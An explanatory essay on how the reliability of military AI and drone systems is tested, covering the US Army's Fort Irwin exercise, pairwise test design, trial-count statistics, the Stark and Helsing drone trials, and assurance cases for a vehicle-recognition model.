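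The organisers gave both sides more freedom than in earlier trials. Col. Shaun Conlin, who coordinated the units and observers, told Borgeson that strictly controlled experiments sometimes reveal too little about whether a system can withstand combat. A soldier at an earlier live-fire demonstration called it an "admin shoot", slang for an exercise that satisfies an administrative requirement, according to The Washington Times (2025).

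The organisers also increased the stress in steps. The exercise's director, Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, said they "began to turn the dials up" as the division moved from west to east, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*. Gradual increases can show the point at which performance starts to fall, provided somebody records each change. Free play makes that point harder to identify, because the enemy's choices also affect what each unit faces. If one company lost its connection more often than another, it may have had worse equipment or a more aggressive opponent.

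### Heat, lost links and weight

Temperatures reached about 43°C during a US Army test, according to Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, which summarises American press reports. Some Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over the antennas, which cooled the equipment enough to work, according to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink*. The Army's programme head for the network said that such remedies are worth trying before the Army pays four times as much for purpose-built equipment. He may be right, but testers should then treat the wet shirt as part of the system and find out how long it works, how much water it uses, and whether somebody has to leave cover to replace it.

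Sgt. Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone, told DefenseScoop that it also overheated when he kept it in the air too long while searching for targets. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on changes to the hardware, software and procedures. A different, water-cooled drone worked day and night.

Ridges and competing radio frequencies also cut connections. Scouts flying the Neros Archer, a small drone piloted through video goggles, placed its antenna away from their observation post so the enemy could not use the signal to find them. When they lost contact, they sometimes had to carry the antenna up a hill, which risked exposing them. Enemy jamming made the video "wonky" until they flew the drone above the jammers' reach.

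Anduril lists a range of more than 12 miles for the Bolt-M, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. Soldiers shared the airspace with the rest of the division and had limited time slots, so they chose to make more flights over shorter distances. These flights don't disprove the company's figure, but they left it largely untested. They may also have been an easy test of the control link, because the signal is stronger when the operator is nearby.

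Weight reduced what soldiers could do even when the equipment worked. On their first day, the scouts tried to carry the Archer's case and 11 batteries to an observation post. They arrived exhausted and afterwards took only two batteries. A supplier's demonstration with a full set of batteries would therefore greatly overstate how long a patrol on foot can keep a drone in the air. The recommended load for another drone, Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1, weighs about 30 pounds, which each team must carry in addition to its weapons, radios, food and water.

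According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’*, some applications in the command software didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Axios reports that some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets.

Soldiers and commanders also described gains. On the first day, 1st Lt. Nicholas LeClair's platoon was down to one armoured vehicle and a few soldiers on foot. They launched a drone from a corner of the valley and, under the exercise's rules, destroyed passing enemy vehicles without exposing themselves. Other scouts said they could see further and needed to leave their vehicles less often. One unit had software that let one operator fly all three of its drones.

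At headquarters, the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, said the shared map had worked well. He could see where his soldiers were and where his staff believed the enemy to be, which helped him move forces and direct fire faster. Soldiers in the field also found the live location tracking useful. Ellis summed up NGC2 as "functional but not optimized", according to U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

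These accounts are fairly good evidence that drones and a shared map helped the division, but much weaker evidence about the AI. Some drones could track a target automatically, but soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets by watching the video themselves. The published accounts give no recall or precision for any recognition software. They also don't compare the enemy positions on Ellis's map with the true ones, although the opposing force had advanced instrumentation, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. If that equipment recorded the positions of the opposing force's vehicles, the Army could still make the comparison.

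### Soldiers' reports and system logs

ATEC, the Army's test command, concentrated on NGC2. Its evaluators collected soldiers' comments in the field and paired them with telemetry, the data equipment records about its own operation. When a soldier reported a faulty application, they looked for the matching entries in its logs to find the cause. The Army had seen the value of this in an earlier Project Convergence. In the U.S. Army's *Rigorous data collection and analysis underpins Army modernization progress*, a test officer explains that data nobody thought about at the time can become very valuable when a problem arises.

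Logs and soldiers' accounts make up for each other's weaknesses. A log can show that a message arrived four minutes late, but only the soldier can explain that the platoon had already moved because of the delay. A soldier may blame the application for a fault that the log can trace to the radio. Using both still misses faults that no soldier notices and no log records, such as an enemy vehicle absent from everyone's map.

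The 4th Infantry Division kept vendors out of the training area because it wanted soldiers to fight without contractors' help. This made the exercise more realistic, but it also meant that no expert was there when something went wrong. Cpl. Emiliano Lopez reported a 30-second delay with the Rogue 1 and said it took up to 10 minutes to assemble or take apart. Teledyne's spokesman called the reported delay "suspect" and said the operators had had very little training. With a 30-second delay, the crew in the earlier 12-second example could not stop an attack.

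Better records could settle many such disputes:

| What a soldier reports | Possible causes | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A delay of 30 seconds | Poor link, wrong setting, mistaken estimate | Times at which each picture left the drone and reached the screen |
| A flight that ends early | Heat, weak battery, too much hovering | Processor temperature, battery voltage and flight path |
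| Enemy vehicles missing from the map | No sensor nearby, lost messages, a filter left on | Sensor coverage, message log and display settings |

When a fault appears during a test, testers can hand the same drone to an experienced operator soon afterwards and ask them to repeat the task. If the fault disappears, the cause is more likely to be training or the controls than the hardware. Vendors could inspect copies of the logs after the exercise while the evaluators keep the originals.

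The distinction matters most to the engineers who have to fix the fault. For a buyer, the drone is unsuitable either way if ordinary soldiers can't operate it after the training they will actually get. But if the Army gave the operators at Fort Irwin less training than it plans to give others, their mistakes may make the problem look worse than it is.

Anduril said its Bolt-M drone was linked to NGC2, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones they tested were on the network, and some didn't know. A preserved record of each drone's configuration would show which ones were connected.

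ATEC aims to brief its first results within seven days of an event and to publish a full report within 60, according to *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026). The full report was therefore due in late September. When DefenseScoop asked about NGC2's performance, ATEC said it was still working on the results. Army leaders had already called the exercise a success on its final day and announced they would extend NGC2 to more units.

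Maj. Christopher Nelson of ATEC told a conference in August that "evaluating AI is tough" and invited industry to suggest better methods, according to AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. ATEC had also never evaluated a data layer, the part of NGC2 that stores information and shares it among applications.

The Army also can't yet simulate complex network failures as well as it would like. Lt. Col. Charles Timm, who led the simulation, told Borgeson that his team hoped to have a better model of effects such as jamming by the next experiment. Adding models takes time because they can interact in unintended ways. Even without a better model, the team could flood the network with messages, and soldiers faced real jammers and hills. But a network that can carry heavy traffic over good links can still fail when links keep dropping.

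Earlier trials had not filled this gap. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) cites an ATEC report on a January and February test that found the communications equipment resilient and effective but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". ATEC planned to examine simulated network failures in later tests. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps was already receiving NGC2's communications and computing equipment by September.

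### Combinatorial testing

At Fort Irwin, the weather and the enemy largely decided which stresses occurred together. With combinatorial testing, testers choose the combinations deliberately. Suppose they vary six factors: temperature, dust, jamming, data loss, decoys and the crew's hours awake. If each factor has three levels, such as low, medium and high, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which would take a year to test at two runs a day.

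Pairwise testing requires only that every level of each factor appears with every level of every other factor at least once. Six factors with three levels each make 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 135 combinations to cover. Each run covers 15 of them. With six factors, some runs must repeat combinations that other runs cover, so the smallest possible plan has 12 runs rather than nine.

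A smaller example shows what this leaves out. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, and four runs cover every pair:

| Run | Temperature | Jamming | Dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cool | Off | Clear |
| 2 | Cool | On | Dusty |
| 3 | Hot | Off | Dusty |
| 4 | Hot | On | Clear |

Across the four runs, the drone faces heat with jamming, heat with dust, and jamming with dust, but never all three at once. Suppose the drone navigates by camera when jamming cuts off satellite signals, and can do so with a dusty lens or a processor slowed by heat, but not with both. It would pass all four runs but could crash on a hot, dusty day under jamming.

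Adding factors increases the number of three-way combinations that a small test misses. Six factors with three levels each have 540 three-way combinations, and 12 runs can cover at most 240 of them. About 33 runs would cover all 540, still far fewer than the 729 needed to test every combination of all six factors.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in ordinary software (medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database). Depending on the product, one or two conditions were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. Machine learning may not follow the same pattern, since a recognition model may respond to a mixture of lighting, angle and background that the testers never listed as factors.

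Pairwise plans can miss failures in other ways. They include only the levels that testers choose, so a plan that tests a drone at 20, 35 and 50°C would miss a failure at 42°C, when the cooling fan starts to shake the camera. They can also miss failures that depend on the order of events, because jamming that begins before take-off may have a different effect from jamming that begins during an attack. Finally, a single success in each combination does not show that failures are rare, because that requires many repeated trials.

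Testers can switch off a jammer in seconds, but they can't quickly change the heat of a desert or the fatigue of a crew, so they will probably do several runs in a row at one temperature or level of fatigue. They should then repeat some of these runs on another day, in case something else about the first day caused the result. A sensible plan uses pairwise runs for broad coverage and adds combinations that experts consider dangerous, such as heat, dust and jamming together.

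### AI-guided drones under jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has exposed drones to jamming on a scale that no test range can match. Most small attack drones there have depended on a pilot who steers by live video. The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or comes near a jammer. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot selects the target while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks it in the camera image for the rest of the flight.

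The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). She put the success rate at 10–20% with manual control and 70–80% with autonomous navigation, so a crew would need five to ten manually flown drones for each hit but only one or two with autonomous navigation. Her report relies largely on interviews in Ukraine, not a controlled trial.

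Other figures suggest the starting point is uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the London think tank RUSI, drew on fieldwork with Ukrainian forces for *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025). Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, counted his unit's missions in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025).

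| Source | What the rate covers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bondar | Manual control | 10–20% |
| Bondar | Autonomous navigation | 70–80% |
| Watling and Reynolds | Drones that reached their target | 20–40% |
| Jajcay | Launched drones that hit and exploded | 43% |
| Jajcay | The same, counting missions that the unit had to decline | 20–30% |

Jajcay's two figures describe the same unit over the same period, but the lower one includes requests that the crew turned down because of weather, technical faults or electronic interference. The higher figure leaves these out and so understates the effect of jamming, since the worst jamming may prevent a launch.

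Guidance that succeeds 75% of the time is five times as good as manual control if manual drones succeed 15% of the time, but less than twice as good if they succeed 43% of the time. Guidance probably helps under jamming, because it removes the need for a link when the link is most likely to fail, but the size of the gain is much less certain. Crews may use guided drones against easier targets or in better weather, and the more skilled crews may get them first. The figures also date from 2024 and early 2025, and both sides have had time to change their jammers and drones.

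For a fairer comparison, testers would use one type of drone and decide at random, before each mission, whether to switch the guidance on. The crew would record every request, including those it declined, and measure the jamming. A second drone could film the result. Testers would also have to count how often the software locks on to the wrong object, because guidance can introduce this mistake and a simple hit rate may not reveal it. They should also include drones that trail a fibre-optic cable for comparison, because jammers can't block the cable. The cable does limit the drone's range and can snag.

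Even good data from Ukraine would not be enough to determine how well a drone would work for another army. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian drone teams often work from fixed positions, while American soldiers would have to carry the equipment with them.

### Limits on reproducing fear and exhaustion

Soldiers at Fort Irwin knew that the enemy was firing blanks. They could feel hot, tired and embarrassed by a defeat, but they had little reason to fear death. Researchers have occasionally tried to create that fear. *Experimental Studies of Psychological Stress in Man* (Mitchell Berkun and colleagues, 1962) describes an experiment in which US soldiers had to fill in forms after hearing that their aircraft was about to crash-land. In another, soldiers had to repair a radio to call for help while they believed that stray artillery shells were landing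 near them. The frightened soldiers did worse on some tasks than comparison groups who felt safe.

These experiments worked because the soldiers did not know they were experiments. A volunteer who has been warned is much less likely to be afraid. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve them today, since the participants could not consent to the danger they thought they were in, and some might suffer lasting harm. Consent is also difficult in the armed forces because a soldier may hesitate to refuse a commanding officer. US defence rules therefore forbid superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision about taking part in research.

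Exhaustion is easier to study, because military training already causes it. Harris Lieberman and colleagues (2002) tested 68 US Navy SEAL trainees after about 72 hours with almost no sleep during the hardest week of their course. The trainees' attention, memory and reaction times had deteriorated severely, and caffeine partly reversed the decline. The trainees would have gone through the same hardship without the study, and army testers could likewise take their measurements during a long field exercise. They would still need safety limits, particularly for anyone driving an armoured vehicle or handling live ammunition.

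Crews tire during a long exercise, but they also get better at using new equipment, so practice may hide the effect of fatigue. Testers can separate the two by comparing the tired crew with a rested crew that has had the same amount of practice. If the rested crew misses 10% of planted faults and the tired crew misses 40%, fatigue probably explains most of the difference.

Testers can only partly reproduce the fear of combat, using substitutes such as noise, time pressure and the prospect of losing to a rival unit. Crews will probably do worse in combat than in a trial, so a buyer should treat the trial's human performance figures as optimistic. If operators in an exercise already need 11 of the 12 seconds available to stop an attack, the buyer should ask for a design that gives them more time.

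## How many trials a reliability claim needs

If a buyer requires a drone to reach its target in at least 90% of attempts, ten successes in ten attempts at a demonstration are not enough to show that it does. A drone that succeeds only 80% of the time would produce the same result in about one demonstration in nine. Testers need more trials to distinguish it from a drone that meets the requirement.

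The number of trials needed depends on how much risk the buyer will accept of a bad drone passing by luck. The usual choice is 95% confidence, which means that a drone below the required standard would pass no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a drone that passes is 95% likely to be good. If nearly all the drones that suppliers submit are bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

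### Deriving the number of trials

Let *R* be the required reliability, the share of attempts in which the system does its job. If trials are independent, a drone with exactly that reliability has a probability of *R*ⁿ of succeeding *n* times in a row. The buyer wants this to be 5% or less:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *R*

For a reliability of 90%, 28 successes in a row are not quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. With 29 the figure falls to 4.7%. A similar calculation gives the number of trials when the buyer allows one or two failures:

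| Required reliability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but good products often fail it. A drone that works 95% of the time, against a requirement of 90%, has only a 23% chance of passing 29 trials without a failure. If the buyer runs 61 trials and allows two failures, the drone's chance of passing rises to 41%. The buyer must choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Otherwise, a supplier who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 29 successes in a row, even with a drone that works only 85% of the time. That would take about 740 trials on average, but a report that covered only the last 29 would show no failures.

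The rule of three is a shortcut for rare failures. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the formula above, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* for a small failure rate *f*. The rule works well for about 30 or more trials.

The rule also shows why no trial can establish that a very rare disaster is rare enough. In Iraq, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights, approximately. To show that a new system does better, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a wrong engagement.

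### The Stark and Helsing drone trials

Two German companies, Stark and Helsing, make attack drones that can circle while an operator looks for a target and then dive into it. In October 2025 both took their drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya and a German army trial near Munster. Stark's drone, the Virtus, missed in all four attempts, two in each country, according to Harici's *'A disaster for Stark'* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, supports the Kenyan count, reporting that Stark brought four drones, launched two and missed with both.

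If the true hit rate is *h*, the chance of four misses is (1 − *h*)⁴. This equals 5% when *h* is 53%, so at 95% confidence the Virtus could have had a true hit rate as high as 53%. Four misses are too few to tell a useless drone from one that hits half the time, but they are strong evidence against a 90% hit rate, since a drone that good would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all four times.

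Helsing's HX-2 drone made five successful attacks in Kenya and hit its targets 17 times in Germany, according to Harici. Helsing (2026) claims hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya, but does not give the number of attempts needed to calculate them. If the HX-2 made 17 attempts in Germany, its true hit rate was probably at least 84%. If it made 20, that lower limit drops to 66%.

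Two other results for the HX-2 include the number of attempts. In Ukraine, it reached its target in 5 of 14 deployments, according to German defence ministry information seen by Politico and reproduced in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Most of the failures came from technical problems such as unstable video, not Russian countermeasures. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports that it scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 sorties at a US Army exercise in 2026, with its software tracking targets under jamming.

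| Drone and place | Hits | Hit rate in the trial | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtus, Kenya and Germany | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0–53% |
| HX-2, Ukraine | 5 of 14 | 36% | 15–61% |
| HX-2, Lithuania | 15 of 17 | 88% | 67–98% |

Each limit in the last column has 95% confidence, assuming that the attempts were independent.

Helsing responded to the Ukrainian figures by saying that it had sent only a "low double-digit" number of drones to the front, too few for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates are normal in combat. The sample is small and 15–61% is a very wide range, but a hit rate near 100% in those conditions is still implausible. The ranges for Ukraine and Lithuania don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Combat, crews, targets or changes to the drone could all have contributed.

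Stark answered that failure is part of its method. The Spectator Australia quoted the company as saying, "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times". Its managing director, Phil Lockwood, told Resilience Media that companies need to make mistakes on the testing grounds. This is a fair defence of a prototype, but a hundred crashes without the number of flights is no more informative about reliability than 17 hits without the number of attempts. Stark also limited what the army could learn in Kenya. According to Harici, it was willing to crash only two of its four drones and did not let soldiers operate them.

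In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, said that the Virtus and HX-2 drones had each shown a hit probability above 90% in recent tests (Kohanets and Frolova, *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*). To support that claim at 95% confidence, each drone would have needed 29 hits out of 29, or at least 45 out of 46. Both have since passed trials with live warheads at Meppen, the Virtus in August 2026 and the HX-2 in November (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). The German procurement agency did not disclose how many drones it launched or how many hit (UA.News, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*), so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence limit for either drone's hit rate.

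### Why 240 runs may be worth only 50

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent. In a real exercise, runs on the same day share the weather, the crew, the terrain and often the same drone. A camera badly adjusted in the morning will also spoil the afternoon's runs. In each country, the two Virtus attempts may have failed for the same reason. In the extreme case, the four misses would amount to two independent trials, and the upper limit on the hit rate would rise from 53% to 78%.

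Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same day are no more alike than runs on different days, and 1 if every run on a given day has the same result. With *N* runs in total and *m* runs a day, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is:

effective runs = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose testers do 20 runs a day for 12 days, and the correlation between runs on the same day is 0.2. Dividing the 240 runs by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 gives the equivalent of 50 independent runs. If none fails, treating all 240 as independent would put the reliability at 98.8% or more, with 95% confidence. With 50 effective runs, the buyer can claim only about 94% at the same confidence level.

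Adding more runs to each day hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same day, a day can never provide more evidence than five independent runs, so 12 days can't provide more than 60. Spreading the same 240 runs over 48 days, five a day, provides as much evidence as about 133 independent runs. Testers can get some of the same benefit by changing crews, drones and locations between runs. For the same reason, an exercise like the one at Fort Irwin, with thousands of soldiers but only ten days in one desert, provides less evidence about reliability than you might expect from its size.

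The correlation is uncertain. Testers can estimate it from whether failures bunch together on certain days, but not when there are no failures. In that case, they have to borrow a value from similar equipment and show how much the result changes with a higher one.

### A separate estimate for each condition

Like an overall recall figure, an overall reliability figure can hide a weakness in one condition. A drone that works perfectly by day and fails one night mission in five would still be 95% reliable overall if a quarter of its missions took place at night.

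If the buyer wants evidence for each condition, each one needs its own full set of trials. Desert, forest and snow, by day and by night, with and without jamming, make 12 conditions. At 59 trials each, showing 95% reliability in all of them takes 708 trials. Spreading 59 trials across the 12 conditions would leave about five in each, and five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

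Even 708 trials may be too few. Each of the 12 results has up to a 5% chance of being wrong through luck, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher. To have 95% confidence in all 12 at once, the testers would need 107 trials without a failure in each condition, or 1,284 in total. If they instead aim for the equivalent of 59 independent trials per condition, but do 20 runs a day in one condition and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2, they would need about 3,400 runs over 170 days.

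Attack drones also destroy themselves. Germany's planned contract for 4,350 HX-2s was worth €267.7 million, or about €61,500 per drone including simulators and other equipment. At that price, 708 launches would cost around €44 million. Testers can save drones by having most of them break off just before impact, but those trials don't test the last moments of the attack.

Engineers normally reduce the number of trials they need by fitting a statistical model that uses results in one condition to help estimate performance in similar ones. Interpolation is unreliable for machine learning, so the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on AI that such methods tend to make a system look more predictable than it is.

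### Stopping early and borrowing earlier data

In a sequential test, the testers check the score after every trial and stop as soon as the result is clear. Suppose the buyer wants to accept a drone that is 95% reliable and reject one that is 85% reliable, with about a 5% risk of error either way. The testers add one point for each success and subtract ten for each failure. They accept the drone if the score reaches 27 and reject it if it falls to −27. A drone that never fails is accepted after 27 trials, while one that fails three of its first six is rejected.

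A fixed-length test with the same risks needs a little over 90 trials. The sequential test would take roughly 40 to 55 on average if the drone's reliability is one of the two values, though it can run longer, especially if the true reliability is between them. The saving depends on independent trials, a system that does not change during the test, and a stopping rule fixed in advance. Stopping whenever the results look good can raise the error rate far above 5%.

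Another way to save trials is to count evidence that already exists. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, describe research for the Pentagon's operational test office that developed Bayesian approaches for using contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulation and operational results together. Bayesian methods start with a stated degree of belief and update it as data arrive. If testers begin by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after *s* successes and no failures:

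probability that reliability exceeds *R* = 1 − *R*^(*s* + 1)

Testers need 28 successes without a failure to be 95% sure that the reliability exceeds 90%. Suppose the supplier has already recorded 40 successes without a failure, but the testers suspect that its trials were easier and count each as half a success. That gives them 20, so they need only eight more of their own.

The weakness is the choice of one half as the weight. If the testers had counted each earlier success as 0.7, they would have reached 28 without flying the drone, and if they had ignored the supplier's trials, they would have had to run all 28 themselves. They cannot calculate the right weight because nobody has measured how much easier the supplier's conditions were. They should therefore fix the weight before they see the new results and also publish the answer for several other weights, including zero. They also need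 to know about every earlier trial, because a supplier who reports 40 successes but omits six failures can mislead them.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

All these methods estimate how often a system fails. Testers also want to know how it fails, and random trials are a poor way to find out. If a fault appears in one mission in 1,000, then 200 representative trials have only an 18% chance of revealing it.

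A deliberate search is much more efficient. A team tries awkward lighting, unusual angles and half-hidden vehicles, keeps the cases that cause errors, and varies them to make the errors worse. The guidebook recommends this method for assessing worst-case performance and more conventional test designs for assessing average performance. Computer programs can automate the search by using each result to choose the next input, but the available tools are designed for testers who have an approved simulation to run them in.

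A search for failures does not measure the failure rate, because the team chooses the cases most likely to go wrong. If the team causes 30 errors in 200 attempts, that does not mean the drone fails 15% of the time. A search that finds no errors does not prove that the system is safe either, since the team may have looked in the wrong places.

To work out how much a discovered fault adds to the failure rate, testers need to know how often the conditions that trigger it occur and how often they cause an error. Suppose the search shows that low sun behind a vehicle confuses the software. If low sun occurs in 2% of missions and causes an error in half of them, it adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate. Testers can get the frequency of low sun from weather records and mission plans, and the error rate from repeated trials in low sun. The frequency will rise if enemy forces discover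 the weakness and start attacking with the sun behind them.

Simulation can supply very many trials for either purpose. After 10,000 simulated missions without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate in the simulator at no more than 0.03%. But if 1% of real missions involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a fogged lens, and the drone fails in all of them, the real failure rate is about 1%. Running a million more simulated missions would not reduce it. The simulated rate therefore applies to real missions only to the extent that the simulator is valid, which is the subject of the next section.

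### What an update does to earlier evidence

Traditional reliability statistics suit parts that wear out. A new gearbox will behave much like those from the same factory that testers have already broken. Software doesn't wear out, and according to the guidebook, the discovery of its defects does not follow the usual statistical models of failure. An update can fix or introduce a fault in every copy overnight.

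If a drone passes 299 trials and its maker then retrains the recognition model, the new model has no test record of its own. The 299 successes are still relevant if the change was small, but that is hard to judge, because retraining on a few hundred extra pictures can alter the model's answers to unrelated pictures. The guidebook states more broadly that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any particular test.

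Regression testing recovers part of the lost evidence. The testers run the new version on the old cases and check whether anything has become worse. If they kept the sensor data from all 299 trials, they can replay it in an afternoon. A perfect score again supports 99% reliability, but only for recognising targets in recorded data, and only if the developers did not use those recordings to prepare the update. The testers would still need new flights to check that the drone steers correctly on the new model's output. The guidebook adds that, for systems that keep learning in use, regression tests have to cover the worst case as well as the average, so the testers should also repeat the search for failures.

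This matters for the German drones because, as UA.News reports, Germany is developing, testing and qualifying them at the same time to get them to troops sooner. The Virtus that missed in 2025 may have little in common with the one that passed in 2026. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* cites a person with knowledge of the programme as saying that Stark was already adapting the German and British versions, which differed from the system in Ukraine. If the 2025 and 2026 versions differ that much, it would be unfair to add the four misses to the later results. If Stark or Helsing changes its software again before delivery, it would also be wrong to credit the delivered version with the hits at Meppen.

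## When a test result holds in the field

Helsing's HX-2 drone did far better at an exercise in Lithuania than in Ukraine, and both results may be accurate. Each result covers only particular flights, so a buyer who expects the same rate elsewhere is assuming that no important conditions will differ. More flights in Lithuania would make the result there more precise, but the buyer's assumption would still need separate evidence.

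### An assurance case for a vehicle-recognition model

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. It forces the author to write down the premises that connect the two. Suppose an army wants to put a vehicle-recognition model on a reconnaissance drone:

- Claim: on daytime missions over farmland, between −10 and 30°C, the model will find at least 90% of military vehicles.
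- Evidence: the model found 930 of 1,000 vehicles in pictures that its developer had never seen. Of these pictures, 800 were photographs and 200 were simulated scenes of snow and smoke.
- Argument: allowing for chance, the model finds at least 91% of vehicles in pictures like these. The drone's missions will produce pictures like these, so the model will find at least 90% there too.

Statistics can support the statement about the test pictures. The step to the drone's missions depends on four premises:

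| Premise | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test pictures represent the missions | A comparison of places, seasons and vehicle types | A winter deployment after a summer test |
| The software has not changed | Matching hashes and settings | An update, or a smaller version made to fit the drone |
| The simulation is faithful | The same scenes, filmed and simulated | Real snow that hides details the simulator leaves visible |
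| The enemy does not adapt | Trials against a team that is free to adapt | Camouflage chosen to defeat this model |

A hostile examiner can defeat the argument by refuting any one of its four premises. If the buyer is 90% sure of each premise, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. If the premises are written down, the army can see which part of its claim to withdraw when one fails. For example, if the simulated scenes turn out to be unrealistic, it can withdraw its claim about snow and smoke and keep a narrower one about clear weather.

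*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) suggests that the Pentagon could require an "AI safety case" before deployment. But a safety case can miss serious dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed such dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The buyer should therefore pay somebody to look for evidence that the system is unsafe.

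### Representative data and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described an example in 2021, according to Defense One. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, though its confidence in its answers was still 90%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the account doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

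Shift can also be gradual. It can come from dirt building up on a sensor or from changes in the landscape that a satellite photographs, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). A model with no training data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold. The report calls detecting these shifts a major challenge, because models cannot reliably identify inputs unlike their training data.

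People monitoring a model can compare its inputs with the test pictures on measures such as brightness, viewing angle and the apparent size of vehicles. This can show that the pictures have changed, but not whether the model is making more mistakes. The model may make few extra errors when snow changes every picture, yet make many because of a small patch of camouflage that barely affects the average measurements.

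They can also watch the outputs. The software in the earlier example finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. When 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are targets, it raises about 68 alarms, and if its recall fell to 50%, it would raise about 59. Chance alone commonly moves the count by about 8, so the software could be missing half the targets without anyone noticing. A rise is also hard to interpret, because an increase to 117 alarms could mean that the false-alarm rate had doubled or that the share of targets had risen from 2% to about 7.4%.

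The most dependable method is to check a random sample of the software's answers, including those for vehicles it did not flag. In this example, a sample of 300 unflagged vehicles would usually contain no missed targets if recall were still 95%, but about three if it had fallen to 50%. Somebody has to identify those 300 vehicles by other means, such as a better camera or a patrol, and in a war there may not be the time or access to do so.

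### Unchanged software

A matching hash shows that the model file hasn't changed, but the images it receives may have. The National Academies warn that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. Developers may also compress a model to run on a drone's small computer, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The compressed model can give different answers from the original, so testers need to test the compressed version.

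Some models keep learning in use. Freezing them stops further learning from invalidating the test results, but Kwik (2025) points out in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that a frozen model can't adapt to an opponent who does. An army can therefore either keep the tested version as it goes out of date, or update it and repeat some of the tests.

### A faithful simulation

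A simulation goes through three checks before testers rely on it. Verification establishes whether the programmers built what they meant to build. Validation establishes whether the results match reality closely enough for a stated use. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulation for that use. A simulator that is good enough to train drone pilots may be useless for testing recognition software, because people can ignore unrealistic textures that the software responds to.

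To validate the simulator's snow scenes, testers could film real vehicles in snow, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and run the model on both. They should set the acceptable difference beforehand and use footage that the simulator's builders did not have when they adjusted it. They should also check whether the model misses the same vehicles in both, because the averages can match even when the misses differ. Suppose the model finds 180 of 200 vehicles in both the real footage and the simulation, but only 4 of the 20 it misses in the footage are also missed in the simulation. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 2, so the simulator is a poor guide to which vehicles the model will miss.

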